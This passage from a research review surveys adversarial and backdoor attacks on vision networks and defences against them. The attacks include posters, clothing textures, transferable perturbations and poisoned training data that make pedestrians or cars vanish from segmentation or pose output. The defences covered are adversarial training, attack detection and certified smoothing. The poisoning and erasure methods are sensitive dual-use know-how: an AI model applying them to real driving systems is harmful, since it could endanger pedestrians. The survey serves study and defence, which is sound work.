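The test was limited to one kind of network, ICNet, which had been the hardest of the four to fool on Cityscapes. The poster had about a fourteenth of the area of a CARLA billboard. Nesti and colleagues couldn't try the scene-specific attack or control the weather, and street corners without traffic were hard to find. Distance and viewing angle changed together during the drive, so the video doesn't show how much each mattered. It also includes no comparison of different lighting.

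They conclude that the weak results in CARLA and on the road cast doubt on whether such attacks matter in practice. That is reasonable for the networks they tested, but a larger poster or a less resistant network might have given a different result.

A patch can also have a more specific effect at close range. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes a patch that was trained in simulation, printed and attached to a real cylinder, which a network then labelled as a cube. The researchers photographed ten arrangements of simple objects from ten viewpoints each. The example shows that a printed patch can make a network predict a chosen class, but it doesn't show how often this happens or whether it would work in a street.

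### Could a billboard erase pedestrians?

The billboard and poster tests were untargeted. Rossolini and colleagues also tried targeted patches on Cityscapes, including some meant to make the network label every pedestrian as the nearest background class. They compared pairs of patches computed for a single picture with universal patches. The table gives the IoU of the attacked class before and after optimisation.

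| Goal | Patches fitted to | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase pedestrians | One picture | 48% → 19% | 56% → 30% | 65% → 26% |
| Erase pedestrians | All pictures | 76% → 73% | 85% → 70% | 89% → 88% |
| Turn road into sidewalk | One picture | 96% → 81% | 96% → 7% | 97% → 0% |
| Turn road into sidewalk | All pictures | 98% → 94% | 98% → 37% | 98% → 12% |

Patches fitted to one picture reduced pedestrian IoU by more than half on ICNet and DDRNet, but universal patches barely reduced it. Pedestrians differ in position and size from picture to picture, so a universal patch would have to work wherever they appear and at any size. Road nearly always fills the bottom of the picture, which may be why a universal patch could change its label on DDRNet.

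A billboard beside a particular crossing falls between the two cases. It has to work on every frame as a car approaches, but only on that street, where pedestrians tend to cross at the same place. A targeted version of the scene-specific attack would test this case directly, but Rossolini and colleagues used that attack only to cause as many errors as possible.

Metzen and colleagues' universal noise hid 92% of pedestrian pixels, but it covered the whole image, including the pedestrians. An attacker who can't alter the pedestrians or most of the image therefore seems to lose nearly all ability to hide them, at least on these three networks.

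### Transformers may be easier to reach from a distance

The reassuring results in the CARLA simulator and on real streets come from convolutional networks. Transformers use information from a wide area of the image, which makes them similar to the context-heavy networks that Nakka and Salzmann found easiest to attack.

Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, from the same research group, later compared 14 segmentation networks in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*. They added noise to a small square at the centre of Cityscapes pictures and measured accuracy outside it. With a square of 100 × 100 pixels, the accuracy of SegFormer, a transformer, fell from 73% to 25% at ε = 16 and to 17% at ε = 32. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone lost much less accuracy.

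Those figures combine three attacks on each image. The researchers aimed each new attack at the pixels that had survived so far, and counted a pixel as wrong if any of the three had changed its label. The figures therefore show how many pixels an attacker can affect across several patterns, but a poster can carry only one. With a larger square of 200 × 200 pixels at ε = 16, a single attack removed about 60% of SegFormer's clean accuracy outside the square, and five attacks together removed about 95%.

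Moving the square from the centre to a corner made little difference to SegFormer, so an attacker would have more choice about where to put a poster. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches* likewise found that the effects of a patch stayed local on convolutional networks but not on transformers.

SegFormer also performed better than most of the convolutional networks when the researchers covered half of the picture with random noise, so it would look like one of the safer choices in a test with ordinary camera faults.

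All of this noise was digital, and the attacker computed it separately for each picture. Someone would have to repeat the poster test on a transformer to find out whether the attack also works when printed.

### Clothing that hides its wearer

A person who wants to disappear from a camera can wear the pattern. In *Fashion-Guided Adversarial Attack on Person Segmentation*, Treu, Le and colleagues designed clothing textures to do this, but only in digital pictures, and nobody printed or wore the clothes.

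The target was YOLACT, a network that outlines each person separately instead of giving all people the same label. For each picture, the attack finds the clothing, picks the most similar of 140 fashion images and repaints the clothes in its style. It then adjusts the texture so that YOLACT detects the person with less confidence and draws a less accurate outline. While adjusting the texture, it randomly tilts, blurs, recolours and compresses the picture so that the texture's effect doesn't depend on exact pixel values.

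Treu and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 pictures from COCO. They measured average precision by comparing YOLACT's output before and after each attack, so a lower score means that fewer people kept their outlines:

| Attack | No compression | JPEG quality 80 | JPEG quality 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 58.4 | 57.9 | 57.0 |
| Projected gradient descent | 3.7 | 56.1 | 61.7 |
| Clothing texture | 18.4 | 19.9 | 20.5 |

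Ordinary adversarial noise was much stronger on uncompressed pictures, but mild compression made it no more effective than random noise, while the clothing texture kept nearly all of its effect. The texture also withstood blurring and resizing, but much of that resistance depended on the random changes made during the search. With mild blurring, for example, the score was 20.8 when the search included those changes and 50.5 when it did not.

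These changes imitate some of what happens between a printed shirt and a camera, but not folds in the fabric, a turning body or the limited range of colours a textile printer can produce. The attack also computes a new texture for each picture, whereas the texture on a real shirt has to work in every frame.

Printed patterns worn by people have worked against object detectors, which draw a box around each person. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers attached an A4 sheet to a pedestrian's chest and filmed the pedestrian from an approaching car. The detector found the pedestrian with more than 90% confidence when the sheet was blank, but missed the pedestrian when the sheet carried the pattern.

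This result doesn't directly apply to segmentation. A detector gives each candidate person one confidence score, and the attacker only has to push it below a threshold. To erase the same pedestrian from a segmentation map, an A4 sheet would have to change the labels of the head, arms and legs as well as the chest. Repeating the drive with a segmentation network, at measured distances and angles and in different light, would show whether it can, but the physical evidence on segmentation doesn't yet include such a test.

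### Glasses, masks and make-up

Researchers have made adversarial glasses, masks and make-up, mostly to defeat face recognition. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* surveys 94 attacks up to 2023, and its list of tasks includes face recognition but not landmark detection. A physical test of an attack on landmark detectors may exist outside that survey, but no example is known that could be compared with the poster or the printed cylinder.

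An attack's success against face recognition is poor evidence that it can move landmarks. A person wearing patterned glasses might be identified as someone else while the software still places the corners of their eyes correctly. Stickers that defeat a face detector, such as those Khabarlak and Koriashkina describe, don't move landmarks either, because the software never finds a face. A program can easily detect that a face is missing, but it may keep using a misplaced eye landmark.

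Qiu and colleagues used glasses to push landmarks out of a region, but the glasses were digital edits. The attack could also alter the surrounding skin, which real frames can't do.

A physical test would need a control, because ordinary objects also disturb landmark detectors. A surgical mask, for example, hides the mouth and chin, so the detector has to estimate those landmarks without direct evidence. A fair test would compare a plain mask with a patterned one of the same shape, or plain glasses with patterned ones, on the same person with the same head positions and lighting. Researchers would measure how much further the pattern moved the predicted landmarks and whether it moved them to the chosen places.

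Some conditions would favour the attacker. Glasses surround the eye landmarks, so the pattern wouldn't have to affect landmarks far from it. A camera facing a driver also sees the face at a fairly constant size, whereas a poster has to work from far away and close up. But the frames have only a thin strip to print on, and the pattern would have to keep working as the head turns.

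## What must the attacker know about the network?

An attacker who doesn't have a segmentation network's weights can often ruin its output by computing the perturbation on a different network. It is much harder to make the network produce a chosen false output this way, and even simple disruption has hardly transferred between face landmark detectors. But an attacker who can tamper with the training data can control the output without seeing the weights.

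### A perturbation for one landmark detector barely affects another

Sun and colleagues computed Landmark Breaker's perturbations, which scatter the landmarks, on each of three detectors, then ran all three on the altered pictures. The table gives the normalized mean error (NME) as a fraction.

| Detector tested | No perturbation | Computed on FAN | Computed on HRNet | Computed on AVS-SAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
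| FAN | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| HRNet | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| AVS-SAN | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.92 |

The perturbation that raises FAN's error to 0.87 leaves HRNet's at 0.05 and AVS-SAN's at 0.09, the same as without an attack. All three detectors were trained on the same dataset, WFLW, so different training pictures or landmark definitions can't explain why the attack fails on HRNet and AVS-SAN.

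Sun and colleagues also tried two tricks that help perturbations transfer between image classifiers. One randomly resizes and pads the picture at every step, so that the noise doesn't depend on exact alignment. The other alternates between steps with and without momentum. Neither trick increased the error on any other detector, and both weakened the attack on the detector it was computed for, from 0.87 to 0.22–0.24 on FAN and from 0.87 to 0.10–0.14 on HRNet.

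Hardly any landmarks can have jumped on AVS-SAN, because the NME didn't rise at all. If 10 of WFLW's 98 landmarks had jumped as far as they do on average in the white-box attack, the NME would have risen by about 0.09. This counts against the suggestion that landmark detectors are harder to fool because they output a series of points, and shifting a minority of them doesn't affect the overall prediction.

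This explanation also doesn't account for the weaker attack on the original detector. A likelier cause is the resizing, which moves every landmark. If the attack still compared the new heatmaps with those of the unresized face, they would differ even without noise, and the gradient would be unreliable. The alternating attack may have used resizing too, since the versions with and without momentum each reached at least 0.85 on FAN by themselves. So although the experiment is good evidence that ordinary landmark perturbations don't transfer, it is only weak evidence that no method could make them transfer.

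### Disruption transfers between segmentation networks, but control doesn't

Metzen and colleagues computed a pattern on FCN-8s to make it output the segmentation map of one chosen street scene. The same pattern made PSPNet's output mostly wrong, but didn't make it match the chosen map. The output's IoU was 8.8% with the true map and 9.5% with the attacker's.

This difference is unsurprising, because with 19 classes a pixel can be wrong in 18 ways. A perturbation that affects the second network slightly differently from the first can therefore still cause errors, but it is unlikely to produce the label the attacker wants at each pixel.

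Metzen and colleagues didn't test their pedestrian-hiding pattern on PSPNet, so their results don't show whether erasure transfers between networks. They also tested the pattern on street pictures from CamVid, using the same FCN-8s without retraining the network. It hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background, compared with 92% and 86% on Cityscapes. An attacker who has the network's weights can therefore do fairly well without pictures from the victim's camera.

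### How to make disruption transfer better

In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (October 2025) present a method for making segmentation perturbations transfer between networks. They argue that a network's use of context protects it from noise that the attacker computed on another network, the surrogate. For example, a network segments a bicycle more accurately if someone is riding it, so the rider can help the network recover from noise on the bicycle. They also argue that ordinary perturbations rely too heavily on the parts of the picture that matter to the surrogate.

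SegTrans addresses both problems by hiding most of the picture from the surrogate:

1. The attacker divides the picture into 16 cells, keeps a random rectangle in each and blacks out the rest.
2. The attacker makes five such copies, each with different rectangles.
3. The surrogate segments the copies, and the attacker adds up the gradients of the ordinary loss.
4. The attacker updates the noise and repeats the process with new rectangles, for ten steps in all.

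The attack therefore looks for

$$\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{j=1}^{5}L\big(f_s((x+\delta)\odot m_j),\,y\big)$$

Here $f_s$ is the surrogate, $\delta$ is the noise, $y$ is the correct map, and the mask $m_j$ is 1 inside the rectangles of copy $j$ and 0 elsewhere. Because little context is left, the noise has to make the surrogate misclassify each fragment almost in isolation.

Song and colleagues tested four convolutional designs (FCN, PSPNet, DeepLabV1 and DeepLabV3+) with three backbones. The table, calculated from their results, shows the mean IoU that remained on Cityscapes at ε = 8. EBAD is an earlier method designed to attack several surrogates at once.

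| Surrogate → target | No attack | Ordinary attack | EBAD | SegTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN → PSPNet | 60.6% | 41.9% | 22.3% | 11.1% |
| DeepLabV3+ → PSPNet | 60.6% | 44.7% | 18.3% | 12.3% |
| PSPNet → DeepLabV3+ | 64.1% | 25.6% | 12.6% | 9.7% |

Across 12 such tests, SegTrans lowered the mean IoU by 8.55 points more than EBAD did, on average. Song and colleagues call the loss in points the "attack success rate", so a rate of 50% means that the mean IoU fell by 50 points, not that the attack succeeded on half of the pictures.

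Some of SegTrans's advantage probably comes from heavier noise. All the methods could change each pixel value by at most 8, but the reported image quality implies a typical change of about 7.5 for SegTrans and 3.2 for EBAD. Heavier noise doesn't explain the whole advantage, because a momentum attack with a typical change of 6.4 still left PSPNet at 26.9% when FCN was the surrogate.

The surrogate's backbone matters a great deal in Song and colleagues' results, although they conclude that the choice of surrogate matters little. On Pascal VOC, noise computed on an FCN with a ResNet-101 backbone reduced the score of a PSPNet with the same backbone from 78.0% to 1.1%. When the FCN used MobileNet, a small backbone for mobile devices, the PSPNet still scored 42.6%. An attacker who correctly guesses the backbone may do almost as much damage as one who has the weights.

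Different backbones might also explain why landmark perturbations transfer so poorly. FAN, HRNet and AVS-SAN extract features in very different ways. Repeating Sun and colleagues' test on landmark detectors with a shared backbone would test this explanation.

SegTrans performs only untargeted attacks. It strengthens the evidence that an attacker can ruin an unfamiliar network's segmentation, but it doesn't show that the attacker could erase only the pedestrians or impose a chosen scene. Its results also don't cover transformers.

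### Attacks that only query the network

An attacker who can run the target network and see its output doesn't need a surrogate. They can change the picture, keep the change if it brings the output closer to what they want, and then try another.

*SegPAR* and the body-pose attack by Mroczek and Kepski both work this way, and both are untargeted. In principle, the attacker could instead keep the changes that bring the output closer to a chosen map, but the search would have little to guide it. Without the network's scores, a change that almost flips a pixel's label looks the same as one that does nothing.

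Queries also take time. Mroczek and Kepski's attack can need 902 queries for one video frame, which would take 45 seconds at 20 queries per second. Metzen and colleagues point out that queries can also cost money and increase the attacker's risk of being identified. If the product reveals the network's output, an attacker could avoid some of that risk by buying a copy and experimenting at home.

### Why poisoned training data gives the attacker control

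Once a backdoor attacker has added triggers to some training pictures and changed their labels, the developer trains the network as usual, which amounts to minimising

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in \text{clean}}L(f(x),y)\;+\sum_{(x',y^{*})\in \text{poisoned}}L(f(x'),y^{*})$$

Here $x'$ is an image with the trigger and $y^{*}$ is the attacker's label map or set of joint positions. The first sum trains the network on its normal task, and the second trains it to output $y^{*}$ when the trigger is present. The developer's training does the optimisation, so the attacker needs neither weights nor gradients, and a targeted goal requires no more access than an untargeted one.

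The attacker does need to control the labels. *Invisibility Cloak* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an attacker could post poisoned pictures online for developers to collect, but that would work only if the developer also used the attacker's labels. If a company hired people to annotate its street pictures, they would label a car with a sticker on it correctly, so the attacker would have to supply the finished dataset, tamper with the annotation or break into the stored data.

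### Making a person vanish from pose estimation

*Invisibility Cloak* describes backdoors that make people "disappear" from the output of pose networks. The trigger is a red square covering 0.4% of the picture. The attacker poisons 100 training images, or 0.08% of the COCO dataset. Poisoning more images brought little gain.

Networks that estimate one person's pose always return a full set of joints, so the attacker has to decide what "nobody" should look like. The paper tests three answers:

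- All joints lie at a single point, which makes the person too small to notice.
- Every heatmap is empty. The network still has to pick a position for each joint, so all of them end up in a corner of the picture.
- The joints form the average skeleton that a normal network outputs for landscape pictures without people.

The landscape skeleton worked best. With DeepPose, which outputs coordinates directly, and ChainedPredictions, a heatmap network, the output for pictures with the trigger matched the landscape skeleton better than the normal network's output matched people's true poses. The single point did about as well as the normal network, and empty heatmaps did somewhat worse. All the networks kept roughly their usual accuracy on pictures without the trigger.

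The weakest result came from a fourth label, the real pose of a person in another picture. Of the four labels, this one comes closest to dictating a pose, so backdoors may be better at hiding a person than at producing a convincing false pose. An attacker could in principle poison a face landmark detector in the same way, but these experiments covered only bodies.

Whether the person disappears depends on the software that uses the joints. A program could easily detect 17 joints at the same point, but the landscape skeleton looks like the network's usual output for an empty scene. Even with that skeleton, a separate person detector might find the pedestrian.

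### Making cars vanish from a street

Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, trained a backdoor into networks so that they labeled cars as road whenever a printed picture of Hello Kitty appeared elsewhere in the scene. The attacker therefore doesn't need to touch the cars. Ordinary adversarial posters haven't achieved the same effect on street scenes.

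In the simplest version, the attacker puts the trigger in a random place in each poisoned training picture. A second version always puts it close to a car. The third uses a random place but also replaces the labels of 50,000 other pixels with classes found elsewhere in the same picture. Lan and colleagues argue that this forces the network to use more of the scene when it labels each pixel, which makes it more sensitive to a distant trigger.

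The table shows the share of car pixels that DeepLabV3 labelled as road on Cityscapes. "Near" means the trigger was within 60 pixels of a car, and "far" means 120 to 150 pixels away.

| Poisoned training pictures | 1% poisoned, near | 1% poisoned, far | 5% poisoned, near | 5% poisoned, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in a random place | 28% | 24% | 62% | 55% |
| Trigger close to a car | 55% | 9% | 82% | 46% |
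| Random place, scrambled labels | 67% | 65% | 92% | 91% |

One per cent of the Cityscapes training set is only about 30 pictures. The backdoor would be hard to notice in an ordinary test. With 5% of the pictures poisoned using scrambled labels, the mean IoU on clean images was 73.3%, compared with 73.6% for a normal network. The transformer SegFormer learned the backdoor more easily than DeepLabV3. With 1% of the pictures poisoned and the trigger in a random place, SegFormer labelled 63% of car pixels as road, more than twice DeepLabV3's share.

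Lan and colleagues then printed the trigger on a large sheet, placed it in outdoor scenes and extracted 265 frames from their videos. DeepLabV3 labelled 60% of the car pixels as road with the simplest version of the attack and 64% with scrambled labels. In the poster tests on unpoisoned networks, by contrast, the errors stayed close to the poster and the attacker didn't choose the false labels.

Trigger size could limit this attack on real roads. When Lan and colleagues used a trigger of 25 × 25 pixels for both training and testing, the network labelled fewer than 1% of car pixels as road. With a trigger of 55 × 55 pixels, about 0.6% of the picture, it labelled 73% of them as road. A printed sheet might therefore have no effect until the car is close enough for the sheet to look fairly large.

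### Backdoors for other goals

*Poisoning the Pixels*, by Zhang and colleagues, extended street-scene backdoors beyond making objects vanish. Its team is different from the one that wrote *Invisibility Cloak*. The table shows the success rates of its attacks on BDD100K.

| False label | ConvNeXt-T | PSPNet | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car becomes person | 93.5% | 90.9% | 93.7% |
| Car becomes road | 94.3% | 93.3% | 91.0% |
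| Road becomes car | 98.4% | 97.8% | 95.9% |
| Sidewalk becomes road | 93.2% | 93.2% | 90.5% |

Three transformers gave similar results, with rates between 90% and 98%. The attack is defined by a pair of classes, so the high rate for turning road into car may only mean that much of the road surface gets the wrong label. It doesn't mean that an attacker can draw a convincing car at a chosen spot.

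The attacker doesn't need to know which network design the developer will train. Zhang and colleagues used a surrogate model to choose the trigger's shape, size, position, number and strength, and different surrogates led to largely the same choices. The shape hardly mattered, since a plain circle or triangle worked about as well as a detailed logo.

They also made the backdoor conditional, so that the network labelled a car as road only if the car was red and carried the trigger. A developer who tested the trigger on a blue car would see nothing wrong. Even with the fewest poisoned samples they tried, the success rate was 90%.

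Promptable models are also vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to a Segment Anything model and could distort an object's outline, erase it or add a false one, each with a success rate of about 91%. They tested this on pictures from chemistry laboratories, so the result is weak evidence about street scenes.

A conspicuous trigger can give the attack away, so an ordinary object would be a better disguise. *ConSeg* reports that earlier backdoors with natural triggers had low success rates because the signal was weak. Its own attack uses natural triggers that fit the scene and is meant to keep the success rate high without an out-of-place pattern such as Hello Kitty.

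## Which defences hold up?

Some segmentation networks now withstand strong attacks at budgets that reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. Developers produce them by training on attacked images, preferably starting from a network that already resists attack. But the tests measure overall error, so they don't show whether an attacker could still erase a pedestrian from the network's output. Mathematical guarantees can rule out every attack goal, though so far only for very small or narrowly defined changes to the image. For face landmark detectors, no defence appears to have passed a published test against a strong attack.

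### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training means training a network on perturbed images so that it resists them. The developer looks for the weights $\theta$ that give

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is an attack on training image $x_i$, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked image correctly. The developer approximates the inner maximum with a few gradient steps. Croce and colleagues point out that an attack with $k$ steps multiplies the computation needed for training by about $k+1$, so developers are tempted to use few steps. The network may then learn to resist only weak attacks.

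Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020), in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, ran into this problem. They trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, using three attack steps at an ε of about 7.7. This mixture made the network less accurate on clean images. They argue that the difficulty lies with pixels near the boundary between two classes, whose labels an attack easily changes. Their method, DDCAT, gives the network three output branches during training:

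- The main branch learns from all pixels of the attacked images, and from clean pixels whose labels survive the attack.
- The auxiliary branch learns from clean pixels whose labels the attack changes.
- The mask branch learns to predict which clean pixels belong in which of the other two.

As the network becomes more robust, clean pixels move from the auxiliary branch to the main one. By the end of training, the main branch handles nearly all of them. The developer then discards the other branches, so the finished network is no slower than a normal one.

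In Xu and colleagues' own test on Cityscapes, a DDCAT-trained PSPNet had a mean IoU of 28.7% under a six-step attack, compared with 2.1% for a normal PSPNet. In 2026, Matyasko and colleagues attacked both kinds of network with 300 steps and six losses. The table shows pixel accuracy on Cityscapes under the single most damaging attack.

| ε | Normal training | DDCAT |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.3% | 94.9% |
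| 0.25 | 6.5% | 62.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 2.7% |

DDCAT helps a great deal at ε = 0.25 but hardly at all at ε = 1, which is about an eighth of the perturbation budget used in training. At ε = 1, the masked-loss attack left 2.7% of pixels correct and TsallisPGD left 4.1%.

Xu and colleagues checked whether a longer attack would do more damage. On Pascal VOC, going from six steps to ten or twenty changed the mean IoU by no more than 2.5 points, which they took as a sign that they were close to the lower limit. But the loss in their attack still gives weight to pixels that are already misclassified. When Croce and colleagues attacked DDCAT on the same dataset with three better losses, pixel accuracy fell to 0.2% at ε = 2. Extra steps may therefore stop helping even when a better attack could do more damage.

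### Starting from a robust network

Developers usually start a segmentation network from a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Croce and colleagues' method, PIR-AT, starts from an ImageNet classifier that was adversarially trained, then continues adversarial training on the segmentation task at ε = 4. Other researchers have published suitable classifiers, so developers don't have to train their own.

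Croce and colleagues measured how much the starting point of training matters by training the same network, a UPerNet segmentation model with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, in different ways. The table gives its pixel accuracy on Pascal VOC under the worst of their three attacks. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Starting network | Attack steps in training | Epochs | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
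| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 86.5% | 44.1% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 86.7% | 50.2% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 88.6% | 71.5% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 88.6% | 71.7% |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs, a network that started from ordinary weights gained almost no robustness. At ε = 4, training it for six times as many epochs nearly closed the gap with a network that started from robust weights, but at ε = 8 it was still 6 points behind. With five attack steps, the network with the ordinary start needed six times as many epochs to do about as well as the one with the robust start. PIR-AT therefore helps mainly by making effective adversarial training take much less computation.

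The PIR-AT network also resisted TsallisPGD, keeping 72.8% pixel accuracy at ε = 8 and 30.7% at ε = 12. These figures can't be compared directly with DDCAT's 4.1% at ε = 1, because the DDCAT network was a PSPNet labelling street scenes and the PIR-AT network was a newer design labelling everyday photographs.

Croce and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using PSPNet with the same type of backbone on Pascal VOC. At ε = 8, PIR-AT kept 50.6% pixel accuracy, while DDCAT fell to 0.0%. PIR-AT's robustness came with lower accuracy on clean images, where its mean IoU was 68.9%, against 75.9% for DDCAT.

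PIR-AT resisted attacks less well on ADE20K, which has 150 classes. There, TsallisPGD cut the pixel accuracy of the same UPerNet design from 70.5% to 27.5% at ε = 8 and to 3.4% at ε = 12. Neither team tested PIR-AT on Cityscapes, so its resistance on street scenes is unknown.

### Could the pedestrians still be missing?

The measured results for DDCAT and PIR-AT come from untargeted attacks, and they are averages over pixels or classes. For PIR-AT on Pascal VOC, the two averages give different impressions of the damage from TsallisPGD:

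| ε | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.7% | 75.2% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 64.7% |
| 8 | 72.8% | 39.0% |
| 12 | 30.7% | 9.7% |

At ε = 8, the network loses about a fifth of its pixel accuracy but nearly half of its mean IoU, so the losses are probably largest for classes that cover fewer pixels. Mean IoU is also a poor measure of performance on any one class. Pascal VOC has 21 classes, so the IoU for people could be zero while the other 20 averaged 41%.

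At 72.8% accuracy, more than a quarter of the pixels are wrong, and pedestrians usually cover far less of a street picture than that. An attacker who concentrated on the pedestrian pixels might erase them all while keeping accuracy above 72.8%. To test this, researchers would have to run an erasure attack like Metzen and colleagues' on an adversarially trained network and count the pixels still labelled as people. For targeted attacks, Croce and colleagues offer only an illustration, in which the ε = 2 attack that filled a normal network's map with grass or sky barely changed the PIR-AT network's map.

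### A newer method with a weaker test

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, changed the attack that produces the training images. Their attack, EroSeg, begins with pixels that the network labels correctly but with less than 80% confidence. It then raises this limit at each step $t$:

$$\tau_t = 1-0.2\,e^{-0.8t}$$

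The limit is 91% after one step, 96% after two and 98% after three. Song and colleagues reason that a network uses context to correct isolated errors, so the attack should flip the uncertain pixels first and then spread to their more stable neighbours. EroSeg also weights foreground pixels more heavily than background ones.

The table shows the mean IoU of DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes after different kinds of training, each using seven attack steps. The test attacks used ε = 8. RP-PGD is an earlier attack that focuses on object regions and boundaries.

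| Training | No attack | 10-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60.1% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| With ordinary attacks | 46.7% | 30.6% | 21.9% |
| With RP-PGD | 50.5% | 32.8% | 24.6% |
| With EroSeg | 50.9% | 33.1% | 25.4% |

Training with EroSeg, called EroSeg-AT, scores less than one point higher than RP-PGD here, and it lowers the score on clean images by nine points. Its score under attack drops by nearly eight points when the attack goes from 10 steps to 20, so a longer attack would probably lower it further.

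Song and colleagues tested their defended networks only with the ordinary attack and one other older method. They didn't use EroSeg, which they found stronger than the ordinary attack, or the 300-step attacks that broke DDCAT. All of their tests were untargeted, so EroSeg-AT's effect on erasure or invented scenes is unknown.

### Landmark training that mostly helps with difficult faces

SAAT, the landmark training method by Zhu and colleagues, uses a second network to add visible disturbances to faces. Some disturbances spoil a face so badly that the original landmark positions no longer make sense. SAAT therefore gives each disturbed face a weight in the training loss:

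$$\beta=\max\big(0,\ \ln(\text{SSIM}+0.5)\big)$$

SSIM is the structural similarity between the disturbed and original faces, measured mainly around the landmarks. The weight is 0.41 at an SSIM of 1 and 0.26 at 0.8. At 0.5 or below, it is zero and the picture has no effect on the detector. With this weighting, a small heatmap detector had an NME of 3.38% on 300W, compared with 3.70% for the best fixed weight that Zhu and colleagues tried and 4.04% when every disturbed face counted fully.

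Zhu and colleagues use "attacks" to include lighting, make-up and skin colour. They tested SAAT on unusual poses, partly hidden faces and faces with surgical masks added digitally. On the masked faces, SAAT reduced the same detector's NME from 10.56% to 7.58%. They report no tests against gradient attacks such as Landmark Breaker, or against an attacker who wants to move chosen landmarks or push them out of a region. SAAT is therefore a good way to improve a detector on difficult faces, but there is no evidence that it stops an attacker.

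### Noticing an attack by comparing crops

A developer can also leave the network as it is and try to detect attacked images. Xiao and colleagues based a test on the way segmentation networks use context:

1. Cut two overlapping squares of 512 × 512 pixels from random places in the picture, one shifted by 32 to 64 pixels from the other.
2. Segment each square separately.
3. Compare the two maps where the squares overlap, using mean IoU.
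4. Repeat with other pairs of squares and average the results.
5. Report an attack if the average is lower than it normally is for clean pictures.

The two maps largely agree on a clean picture. Cropping an attacked picture changes the context for which the attacker computed the noise, so the noise affects the two squares differently.

Xiao and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. With five pairs of squares, the AUC was 100% on Cityscapes. Five pairs contain about a quarter more pixels than one full Cityscapes image, so the test takes fairly little compute.

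Another test used an attacker who knows about the detector. This attacker picks random squares and computes noise that produces the false map both in those squares and in the whole picture. The detector's AUC stayed close to 100%, probably because it picks different squares. A detector that blurred the picture and looked for changes in the map worked well until the attacker allowed for the blur, after which its AUC fell to 0% in some settings.

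That is better evidence than Maag and Fischer have for their entropy detector, which they tested only against an attacker unaware of it. But Xiao and colleagues' attacker appears to use a fixed set of squares. An attacker who sampled new squares at every step, much as Nesti and colleagues varied the position of their patches, might find noise that works in nearly all of them.

The attacks in these tests also replaced the whole map, for example with Hello Kitty, a single colour or a scene without cars. Erasing one pedestrian would leave almost all of the map unchanged, so the two squares would agree nearly everywhere. The mean IoU used by Xiao and colleagues might make the erasure even harder to detect, because it averages only over classes that appear in both maps. If a pedestrian were missing from one map, the person class could drop out of the average. Their results therefore support detection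 of whole-map replacement, but not of selective erasure.

Xu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that detecting an attack doesn't correct the network's output, so the vehicle or other machine still lacks a reliable segmentation map after an alarm.

### Guarantees for pixels

Defences that preprocess the image to remove an attack have a poor record against attackers who know about them. JPEG compression removed much of Landmark Breaker's effect on one detector, but that attack wasn't designed to withstand compression. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found that simple white-box attacks easily broke most existing patch defences, which relied on preprocessing. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget, known or unknown, can succeed.

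The main certified method for segmentation is randomised smoothing. The developer adds random noise to many copies of the picture, runs the network on each and lets the copies vote on every pixel. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines the smoothed output for pixel $i$ as

$$g_i(x)=\begin{cases}c_i & \text{if } P\big(f_i(x+\eta)=c_i\big)>\tau\\ \text{no label} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

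Here $c_i$ is the class with the most votes, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\tau$ is the share of votes required. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the general formula for the radius within which a prediction can't change:

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the top class has probability at least $\tau$, the second has at most $1-\tau$, so the radius is at least $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$, this bound is 0.25 × 0.674 ≈ 0.17.

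The developer can only estimate each pixel's label probabilities from a limited number of noisy copies of the picture, so some guarantees may be false. In a picture with a million pixels, an error rate of 0.1% per pixel would produce about 1,000 false guarantees. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) introduced SegCertify, which limits the chance of even one false guarantee in the picture and leaves uncertain pixels unlabelled. It certified up to 88% of pixels as correct on Cityscapes.

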